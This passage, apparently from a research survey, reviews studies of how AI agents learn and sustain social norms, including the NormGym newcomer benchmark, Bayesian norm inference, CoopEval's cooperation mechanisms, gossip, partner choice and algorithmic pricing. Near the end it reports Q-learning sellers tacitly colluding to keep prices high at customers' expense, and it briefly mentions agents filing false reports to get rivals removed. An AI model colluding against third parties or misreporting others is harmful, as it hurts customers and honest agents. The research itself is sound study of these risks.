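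Language models also have trouble separating enforced rules from habits. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a model in a group whose members shared their reasoning with it only if the model followed an unstated rule. The model often copied individual members' habits along with the rule. When the researchers limited its answers to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, both its accuracy and its compliance with the real rule generally fell sharply.

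### The case against useless rules

In the berry game and the 2019 model, silly rules help only while agents lack skill at enforcing rules or information about whether others will enforce them. After that, the rules only make agents give up harmless food or spend resources on signaling.

Practice at enforcement can also strengthen harmful norms. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues put people in groups of four, where each unit contributed to a common fund returned 0.2 units to every member. Each unit therefore benefited the other three members but lowered the group's total by 0.2. People contributed an average of 0.7 units a round when they could not punish each other and 3.4 when they could. Those who could punish earned 10.8 units less over the experiment. In a follow-up, more than half of the participants rated contributing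 nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was best for the group. Contributing looks generous and usually is, so people had little reason to suspect from the norm's content that it was harmful.

Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) also studied contributions that were inefficient for the group, but in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* they argue that even a bad norm can encourage friendly exchanges. They found that people contributed more when they could reward each other.

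Useless rules are especially a problem when agents cannot comply with everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that treats all enforced rules as equally important would reduce its compliance with all of them equally, when it should keep the important ones and compromise on the rest. But they also ask whether ignoring useless rules altogether could do damage. If many self-driving cars joined human traffic and did not help enforce its minor customs, drivers would have fewer chances to learn whether others still upheld the important rules.

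A designer might get the benefit with fewer drawbacks by using a pointless taboo during training and dropping it later, since enforcement skills apply to any taboo. But the relapses in populations with one taboo suggest that agents might need continued practice to keep punishing only offenders.

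## Newcomers learning a community's unwritten norm

The agents in the berry game learned their taboos together over a long training period. On a real platform, agents come and go, and once the original agents leave, a norm lasts only if newcomers can learn it. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that established norms tend to persist, and that newcomers adopt them by watching who gets sanctioned.

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call the ability needed to learn a community's unwritten norms normative competence. They define it as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviour and adjust later actions. They argue that AI agents need it because norms keep changing, so no fixed set of values learned in training can cover them all. Li and colleagues built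 NormGym to measure this ability in current language models.

### A café with a hidden rule

NormGym is a simulated grid world with ten layouts, including a café, a bank and a library. The newcomer is the AI model under test, and it shares the space with five to nine residents, whose movements follow a script. Every agent wears orange, green or blue and has an errand, such as going to a seat and then leaving. One rule from a set of 50 is in force, and nobody tells the newcomer which one.

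| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter runs in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

An agent gains 10 points for each completed goal and loses 0.1 for each step and 5 for each collision. An agent that breaks the rule loses 20 points, as many as both goals earn together, and is marked for one step with a red cross visible to everyone. The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to work out the rule. One resident at a time ignores the rule, so the newcomer usually has offences to observe.

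Suppose the rule is that nobody may leave through the bottom door. An orange newcomer walks to its seat, then leaves by the nearest door, which is the bottom one. It earns 20 points for the errand, loses 20 for breaking the rule and gets a red cross. Five of the library's nine rules about doors fit this outcome: the bottom door is forbidden, everyone must use the left door, everyone must use the right door, and two rules that give each colour its own door.

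An orange resident now leaves by the left door and gets no cross. This eliminates the rule that everyone must use the right door, and the colour rule that sends orange agents there. A green resident then leaves by the right door, also without a cross. This eliminates the rule that everyone must use the left door, and the remaining colour rule, which sends green agents to the bottom door. One penalty and two ordinary exits by other agents are therefore enough to identify the rule. The newcomer's task is harder than this because it has never seen the list of rules. It must also consider, for example, whether its offence was moving on the wrong turn.

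At every step the model writes down its best guess at the rule. After 200 steps the guess is fixed, and the model takes three tests in the café and three in a layout it has not seen. Li and colleagues arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule. For the bottom-door rule, for example, they put the newcomer's seat close to the bottom door. To pass, the newcomer must complete both goals without breaking the rule, so it cannot pass by standing still.

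### How often newcomers succeeded

| Newcomer | Passed in the café | Passed in new layouts | Goals completed in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human run for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller open models passed less than 5% of the tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now offer newer models than the three in the table, but Li and colleagues did not test those newer models.

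GPT-5.6 Sol passed about twice as many tests when it knew the rule, so most of its failures came from not finding the rule rather than being unable to follow it. A designer who has written a rule can therefore get most of the benefit by telling newcomers the rule when they arrive. Learning by observation matters for unwritten norms, such as the dominant berry colour that Vinitsky and colleagues' agents settled on.

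The human score shows that people can learn these rules, but not that the average person does better than the models. Fifty people each tried two of 25 randomly selected norms, an average of four attempts per norm, and only the best attempt counted. With four attempts per norm, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would score about 94%.

Li and colleagues also trained a separate ordinary deep Q-learner for each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for offences and collisions, these learners completed nearly all their goals in the café. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting, completed at most 16% of their goals and passed at most 12.7% of the tests. The size of the penalties probably explains much of this. Ignoring the even-turns rule on a 20-step walk means about ten offences and a loss of 200 points, whereas waiting through a 100-step test loses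 only 10. Heavy penalties can thus teach a selfish learner to wait, which hinders others little but leaves its goals unmet.

### Learning mainly from their own offences

To see how the language models learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every model's written guesses at the rule, including its own, against the true one. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the rule and being penalised. Guesses improved most after a model's own offence, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after residents complied. People who took the test mostly reported relying on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience.

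In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model kept its guess until it received a penalty itself.

The prompt design may explain part of this gap. In Li and colleagues' published templates, a model receives a text notice when it breaks the rule, and its memory keeps up to five of its older offences. Another agent's offence appears only as a red cross in the picture for that step, and the record of recent steps lists the other agents' positions but not their penalties. Recording everyone's penalties in the same way would show how much of the gap remains. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because in the example above each new step contained about three moves that contradicted the guess.

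Models also tended to infer too many rules. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more, and 43% of the rules it listed had no basis in the real norm. In one case it correctly described a bent queue but also invented an exit route and areas to avoid. It still had the highest score, probably because obeying a false rule often only lengthens a route. The test penalises an agent for missing a real rule but not for obeying a false one, unless the false rule keeps it from its goal.

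A newcomer can also have trouble telling a rule from a habit. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the residents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still passed every test on six of them. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the forbidden door.

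Wynn and colleagues found far more copying of habits, but their newcomers had less to go on. A red cross points to a single move, whereas an offender in their debates submitted a whole written answer and received only the words "No response." Even with a leading model, a record of the newcomer's last ten debates was not enough for it to learn the norm. It did much better when a model also compared its draft with the group's messages and edited the draft to fit. When that model also examined which earlier drafts the group had rejected, the copying of habits fell somewhat but did not end. Children copy pointless actions too, often because they take them for norms, but they copy less when doing so has a downside.

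### Training models to judge others

If models neglect what other agents do, practice at judging others' actions might help. Li and colleagues tried this with a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, training it on 33 norms and testing it on the other 17. In separate exercises, the model chose a permitted action for itself and judged whether another agent's move broke the rule.

Training on both exercises raised the model's accuracy at judging moves from 53.4%, close to guessing, to 83.6% on norms it had never seen. But its success rate in the full café test rose only from zero to 13.7% (seven of 51 tests), and its guesses still barely changed after it observed other agents. The model had learned to judge a move when asked, but did not use this skill to work out a rule while running an errand. A larger model might make better use of the same training.

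NormGym is also simpler than most communities. It has one rule at a time, the rule never changes, and every offence brings an immediate and correct penalty. The residents follow a script regardless of what others do, and the program deducts the points, so by the test used here the café has a rule but not a norm that its members sustain. The newcomer cannot punish anyone. Even a perfect score would not show that the rule would survive once newcomers had replaced all the residents.

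### Assuming that a norm exists

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated agents that assume everyone shares the same norms and that learn from others' compliance. When somebody passes up an obvious gain, an agent treats this as evidence of a norm against taking it. The agents live among apple orchards and a river that needs cleaning. They start with a list of 68 possible norms and give each a 5% probability.

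A simplified example shows how the inference works. A resident passes an apple on somebody else's land. An apple is worth 1 point, and the learner is considering a norm whose violation would cost the resident 1 point. In the model, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. With no norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, so the resident leaves it with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. With the norm, both actions are worth 0, and the resident leaves the apple half the time. Leaving it is therefore 1.86 times as likely if the norm exists. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 1.86 each time this happens:

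| Apples left untouched | Probability that the norm exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 9 | 93% |
| 10 | 96% |

The learner acts on a norm once its probability reaches 95%, which here takes ten untouched apples. If it then saw somebody take an apple, the probability would fall to just under 95%, and one more untouched apple would restore it. Because the learner assumes that everyone follows the same norms, it can pool observations of different residents. If it learned three residents' habits separately, it would need ten observations of each.

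The inference relies on knowing what others want. A resident that does not like apples would leave them alone even without a norm, but the learner would still count this as evidence for one. The right norm must also be among the candidates the learner considers, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could supply these. A system in which a language model proposes rules and a separate calculation tracks the evidence from everyone's behaviour might then address the weakness found in NormGym.

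In the main experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms. These included bans on stripping an orchard and on taking apples from another agent's land. Others required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted and farmers to pay cleaners in apples. The learner acquired most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas learners that rely on trial and error and sanctions need millions. But it tended to conclude that farmers had no duty to pay, because a farmer had to chase its cleaner around the map to hand over the apples and often failed.

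Like Claude Opus 5, the learner acquired norms that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four in a list of 13. Some of the others were weaker versions of a real norm, such as a duty to clean the river at 40% pollution when the true threshold was 30%. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies a similar method to medical data and adds an outside check on what agents infer, because mistakes in that setting are serious. Such a check again requires somebody with the authority to say which norms are real.

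These agents comply because they have a built-in aversion to breaking norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that designers can often build machines that want to comply, and that sanctions matter where nobody controls the agents' motives. Agents with different owners are in that position. A purely selfish agent could use the same inference to predict what others will do or punish, but it would comply only if doing so benefited it.

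### What survives when members are replaced

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms could outlast the agents that started them. Each of six agents lived for a fixed number of steps and was then replaced by a newcomer that considered every norm unlikely. Three experienced agents supplied the norms at the start. The ban on overpicking passed between generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties disappeared even when agents lived for 600.

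A newcomer could learn the ban from all five other agents, but a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents' way of handling doubt made this worse, because every ten steps each agent randomly selected which norms to follow, with a norm's chance of selection equal to the agent's confidence in it. A ban can survive such interruptions, but a duty that takes 20 steps must be selected at least twice in a row, so an agent 80% sure of the duty would complete it only 64% of the time. Others would then see less compliance than the agent's confidence warranted, become less confident themselves, and comply even less, so the norm could disappear without anyone defecting.

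People can lose part of a norm as they pass it on. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose parking spaces at the same moment. Players paid a high price if they chose the same space, and both got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. Early pairs invented procedures for coordinating their choices. In one, a player took the cheapest space in a suitable colour, the partner took the next cheapest, and they swapped roles every round.

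The researchers taught each of 1,348 new participants one of three such procedures and checked that they understood it. Among pairs who had learned the same procedure and could talk halfway through, 59% used it faithfully. Pairs who had learned different procedures often fell back on a simpler one when they could not talk, but a chance to talk largely prevented this. NormGym's newcomers cannot ask anyone about the rule, but a designer could easily let them.

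The simplified procedures still kept the players out of each other's way, but the players no longer swapped roles, so the same player got the cheaper space every time.

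## Language-model agents under four cooperation mechanisms

NormGym's newcomers had to infer a hidden rule from penalties. But a language model can also read a game's rules in plain English and reason about them before its first move, so a designer can test new rules without training agents for thousands of episodes. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four rule changes that, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They told every model to maximise its own points and did not change its goals.

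### Four games and four mechanisms

The researchers used four social dilemmas. Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. In the public goods game, each of three players may contribute 1 point. The game multiplies the total by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players, so a contributor gets back half a point from its own contribution.

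In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting a price of 5 with a price of 4 therefore earns 6 instead of 5. Sellers have the same incentive to undercut at every price above 2, so both end up charging 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a second player decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate. The second player always earns more by keeping the returns, so a rational investor holds back and both get 4.

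The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every possible combination of them played three times. The prompts left out the games' names and used neutral codes for the actions, so that the models would be less likely to repeat a familiar answer.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see their last three rounds |
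| Basic reputation | Players get new partners every round and see what those partners did in their last three rounds |
| Extended reputation | Players also see what their partners' earlier partners had done |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator act for them, following a published plan that depends on who else has delegated |
| Contracts | Players may agree to pay each other sums that depend on what they do |

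The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts. Each player proposed one, all the players voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. Under every mechanism, players can still take any action from the original game, and none of the mechanisms adds points from outside.

### How selfish players can sustain cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, for all the mechanisms, if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, the changed game has an equilibrium that reaches it. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. In the proof, everyone follows a cooperative plan, and the players punish any deviation by returning to the original equilibrium, which here means defecting.

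In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an 80% chance of another round gives an average of five rounds. Two players who keep cooperating expect 10 points each. A player who defects at the start gets 3 points, then 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 7. Cooperation is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.

Under reputation, new partners carry out the punishment. They need the extended record to distinguish a player who exploited a cooperator from one who punished a defector. With the basic record, or with one that covers only recent rounds, the researchers prove a weaker result, that nobody gains by being the first to defect. If someone did defect, the others might not want to carry out the punishment they had threatened.

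Mediation removes the need for a future. Suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player's payoffs are then:

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates directly | Partner defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Player cooperates directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

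Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too.

A contract can go further. Suppose it requires each player to pay 2 points to a partner who cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps 2 points. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 points and pays 2, leaving 1, while the cooperator ends up with 2. Once both have signed, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

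Universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism. A player whose partner will defect in every round does best to defect too. Delegating gains nothing if the partner never delegates, and signing a contract has no effect if the partner rejects every contract. The theorem shows that selfish players can sustain cooperation, but it does not show that they will reach it.

### How much the models cooperated

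The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models obtained. A score of 0% means they earned what universal defection would give, and 100% what universal cooperation would give.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Basic reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
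| Extended reputation | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The other models therefore cooperated under the mechanisms mostly because of the rules, and the reasons they wrote usually referred to their own payoffs.

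A high average payoff can hide one model's losses. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from universal cooperation. This is possible because contracts move points between players. Claude's result varied widely between the three repeats, so it is weak evidence of a lasting disadvantage. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts.

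### Selecting the models that earn more

Users might switch to whichever model earns the most. The researchers simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and increasing the shares of those that earned more than average over 1,000 steps, without changing the models themselves. With no mechanism, the population's score fell from 7% to 2%, because models that sometimes cooperated died out. The score rose to 99% with repetition and to about 100% with either mediation or contracts. The researchers did not run this test for reputation, because partners change every round and the results do not give a payoff for each fixed group of models.

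Selection favoured cooperation here because the mechanisms made exploitation unprofitable once few easy victims remained. Selection can have the opposite effect where low contributors face no such penalty. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six players must fill a shared pool to a target to avoid a possible disaster. Whatever happens to the group, players who contribute less than others at the same table have a higher expected payoff than them. When the whole population played at one table, selection favoured the model that contributed least relative to the others. At a 90% risk of disaster, the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, against 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 with random mixing, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

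### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The mechanisms differ in what a player has to believe about others to have reason to cooperate. After signing a good contract, a player does best to cooperate even if it knows nothing about its partner. Repetition gives it reason to cooperate only if it expects its partner to reciprocate, and reputation only if it expects strangers to read its record and reward a good one. Uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies appeared in 58% of the models' written reasons under reputation, more than under any other mechanism.

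Contracts and mediation also let weaker models benefit from stronger ones, because a group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval. Players then accepted the winning contract more reliably than they delegated to the winning mediator. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, which explains why mediation did worse than contracts until selection had reduced these models' shares.

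Reputation often failed from the first round. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini began by defecting or undercutting at least half the time, which left many agents with bad records. Models then defected against 80–100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so a good record brought little reward.

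In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 point in the current round, and a partner's cooperation is worth 2 points in any later round. If the defection stays visible on the player's record for three rounds, a rough calculation shows that it is unprofitable only if it lowers each new partner's chance of cooperating by more than about 26 percentage points. Partners that distrust good records as well as bad ones may not treat the two differently enough to make defection unprofitable.

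Two other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. The extended record led to less cooperation than the basic one, although the full theorem depends on the extended record. Under reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was also higher when another round was less likely, even though a good reputation should then have been less valuable. The models may have had trouble reading long histories, which could explain the first result but not the second.

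CoopEval's reputation mechanisms also lacked partner choice. The program assigned partners at random, so the models could see records but could not avoid defectors. The learners in the 2020 control were in a similar position and ended up defecting.

### Giving language models a choice of partner

The closest experiment to partner choice is in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which studies multi-agent systems built on large language models. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner in words, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep the connection. It can also gossip about the partner to others, who may then cut their own connections. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games, cooperation collapsed unless agents had this system. With it, cooperators formed tight clusters and isolated exploiters, and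 removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation. But *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study seeded the population with altruists, so not all the agents were selfish.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested a selfish instruction. Eight agents played 16 rounds, and a cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, the same ratio of benefit to cost as in Rand and colleagues' experiment with people. After each round, the program offered agents connections to drop or add. Agents told to maximise their own wealth cooperated 89% of the time, compared with 65% under a neutral instruction. The study had no control with fixed connections, so it does not show whether partner choice affected cooperation.

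Some of its results suggest that it did not. In one set of runs that mixed four models, the agents soon averaged 6.5 connections out of a possible seven, so only two of the 28 possible connections were missing. The two agents running on Phi3 defected in 72% of their decisions, but the others can't have excluded them, and cooperative models kept cooperating with defectors they could have dropped.

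Partner choice also had little effect on low contributors in a larger game. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), 12 agents played a public goods game in groups of four. After each round, the agents rated their groupmates, and the program used the ratings to form the next groups. Low contributors received worse ratings and weaker connections, as intended, but hardly raised their contributions. Letting agents discuss what to contribute had an estimated effect nearly six times as large.

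The rules may explain why low contributors had so little reason to change. An agent with poor ratings still got a place in a group unless the others excluded it altogether, which happened to fewer than 1% of agents. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, agents with bad records lost whole games worth 3 points each. Muralidharan and colleagues' agents were also not purely selfish, because each prompt assigned a random degree of concern for the group.

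Language models may also choose partners for reasons unrelated to cooperation. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) found that models given a personality tended to pick partners with a different personality. A designer who gives models a record of past behaviour therefore cannot assume that they will use it to choose partners.

### Gossip between agents that never meet again

Zhu and colleagues tested selfish models in a setting where agents could not choose their partners and victims could not retaliate. No pair met twice. In each encounter, one agent, the donor, could give up a small amount to bring the other a larger benefit. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Only those two agents saw what had happened, so the others had to rely on the message.

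Without gossip, defection is the only equilibrium. Honest gossip adds a cooperative equilibrium if there is no known last round and agents care enough about the future, but universal defection remains an equilibrium.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped anyone, and the other two helped 36% and 8% of the time. With gossip, all eight helped at least 60% of the time, and five did so at least 94% of the time. Reasoning models cooperated more when the future mattered more, as the theory predicts. When they knew which round was the last, they mostly defected despite the gossip, while some ordinary chat models kept cooperating at a loss.

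The agents gradually stopped helping a defector as reports about it accumulated. Most models also earned more than a pair of defectors that praised each other and spread false criticism, because agents compared messages with their own experience. Reports are more dangerous when they trigger automatic penalties. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that badly behaved agents used false reports to remove well-behaved competitors, and that tracking each agent's reliability reduced the damage.

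Agents cooperated more when messages used words instead of bare labels. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which digit was good. The same problem arose in Anastassacos, García and colleagues' reputation experiment, where some populations of Q-learners did not settle on a shared meaning for their labels. Language models have already learned that praise is good and that people expect help to be returned.

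### Cooperation learned in the game or brought from training

This prior knowledge makes it hard to tell what the models learned from the environment. Lin and colleagues, who trained a learner to respond to reputations using only its own payoffs, see the gossip experiment as a test of whether language can coordinate agents that are already capable. They see their own experiment as a test of whether agents can discover cooperation through reputation by learning alone.

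Huynh and colleagues looked for cooperation that incentives cannot explain. In their game, each of six players starts with 40 units and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, or 20 per player, a disaster may destroy everyone's remaining units. At a 10% risk of disaster, a player who contributes nothing keeps an expected 36 units if the group misses the target, while a player who contributes an equal share keeps 20 if the group meets it. At a 90% risk, the expected 36 units fall to 4.

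Under the basic prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, giving up units without helping anybody. Because that prompt did not state a goal, the researchers then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The table gives average contributions under that instruction.

| | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best equal contribution for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 |
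| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The instruction removed most of the pointless contributions by Claude and Gemini, but both still contributed the same at a 10% risk as at 90%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution to the fair share. A player that strongly dislikes risk might contribute 20 units to avoid a small chance of losing everything, so the results at 10% are not conclusive on their own.

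Other tests under the basic prompt also suggest a fixed habit. Three models usually identified the more profitable strategy when asked separately, yet contributed about the same at low and high risk. With scripted partners, the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and the fair share was the best choice in all 186.

Comparisons with people suggest that such habits are common. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people cooperated much more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. Most of the small open models it tested either cooperated at a high rate with both kinds of partner or cooperated more with changing ones. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), none of 12 models cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma at the usual human rate of 20–50%. Each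 either cooperated far more than people do or did not cooperate at all.

CoopEval is less open to this objection than most studies, because nearly all its models defected when no mechanism was in place. But its models read the rules and applied what they already knew about retaliation and contracts, whereas the Q-learners in 2020 had discovered retaliation by trial and error. A designer may not mind where the knowledge came from, but has to check that a model is responding to the incentives and not just cooperating out of habit, because the habit can fail when the partners or the payoffs change.

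### Which of these arrangements are norms

Contracts produced the most cooperation, but they don't meet the test for a norm. Once a suitable contract is in force, each player does best by cooperating, whatever the others do, and the program collects the payments. The contract works like the direct fine described at the start, except that the players write it and receive the money. Someone must still observe every action and enforce the agreement. Mediation has a similar limit, because the mediator withholds cooperation from players who stay out, and players have to trust it to follow its plan.

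Repetition is closer to a norm because the partners themselves can retaliate, but each arrangement involves only the players in one game. Tewolde and colleagues analyzed the models' reasons and almost never found mention of conforming to a social norm.

Gossip is the strongest candidate. Agents are free to refuse to help, but most keep helping, and those that refuse lose help that strangers would otherwise have given them. Direct evidence is missing for the third condition, that the same agents would behave differently in a group with a different pattern. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides some indirect support by tracing agents' favouritism to what they had seen their group do.

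Muralidharan and colleagues came closer to testing it. They replaced four of the 12 agents with newcomers whose prompts set their idea of an acceptable contribution at half the group's level. When they did this after 20 rounds, the gap between the newcomers and the others nearly closed within five rounds. When they did it after only ten, some of the gap remained. The newcomers seem to have adapted to the group, and to have adapted more fully when its pattern was better established.

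In the same study, researchers privately asked agents what others usually contributed and what they ought to contribute, the two kinds of expectation in Bicchieri's account of norms. Agents came to agree on both, though less on what they ought to contribute. But asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units out of 10, because the answers became part of each agent's next prompt. The researchers also warn against treating the answers as evidence of what a model represents internally. A cleaner test of the third condition would place copies of one model, instructed to be selfish, in two gossiping communities, one where agents already help and one where they already defect, and compare how the copies behave.

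## Norms that benefit their followers and harm others

Most of the experiments so far measured harm only among the agents in the game. Some of those agents did badly, such as newcomers whom strangers defected against and foragers shut out of a guarded territory. But cooperation within a group can also harm people who take no part in the game. When competing sellers cooperate, for example, they harm their customers by keeping prices high.

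### Two sellers and their customers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers set prices by Q-learning. The products are similar but not identical, and each unit costs 1 to make. Customers buy from one seller or from neither. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the share of potential customers it attracts is

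e^(4(2 − p)) / [ e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1 ]

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option to buy nothing. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 for each. If these were the only two prices, a seller's profit per 100 potential customers would be:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
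|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating means charging the higher price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ranking of payoffs from a slightly different model of demand.

The sellers' cooperation harms customers. If both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.92, the two sellers together gain about 23 per 100 potential customers. Those customers together lose about 39 in consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would pay and the price, and 21 of them stop buying.

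Calvano and colleagues measure excess profit on a scale where 0% is the profit at the Nash equilibrium and 100% is the profit under monopoly. On this scale, 85% would mean a profit of about 32 per 100 customers, compared with 22.3 at the Nash equilibrium.

Sellers could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each saw both prices from the previous round and valued the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's. They could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance. They chose prices at random at first and explored less over time, until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Over a wide range of learning settings, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%.

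### What follows a price cut

To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its own price in the next round, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both returned to their earlier prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

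Sellers that could not remember past prices, and so could not retaliate, ended up charging close to competitive prices. So did sellers that gave little weight to the future. Like cooperation with a Tit-for-Tat player, high prices therefore seemed to depend on patience, a record of the other's last action, and retaliation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that retaliation keeps prices high. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and found the same response to a forced price cut, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then switched learning off and ran further tests. When they forced a seller to raise its price, the rival's price dropped in much the same way as after a cut. They also matched the sellers with a program that charged a high price until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price permanently.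 Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.

They calculated that the most profitable long-term plan against each seller's actual partner would have earned, on average, 17.5% more than the seller was earning. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the figure was 10.4%. The sellers had not found these plans because they had almost stopped exploring by the time prices settled.

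Calvano and colleagues report some contrary evidence. After a small forced price cut, both sellers then charged even less than the cut price, which is hard to explain if prices just drift back to their earlier level. In the settings they studied most closely, about half the pairs were also in equilibrium along the path they actually followed. The two sets of results are compatible if retaliation makes a single cut unprofitable but is too weak to stop a seller that plans several moves ahead. Nobody has run the same audit on the populations that learned to cooperate through partner choice, and their cooperation might also depend partly on agents not finding the best way to exploit it.

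### A norm between two sellers

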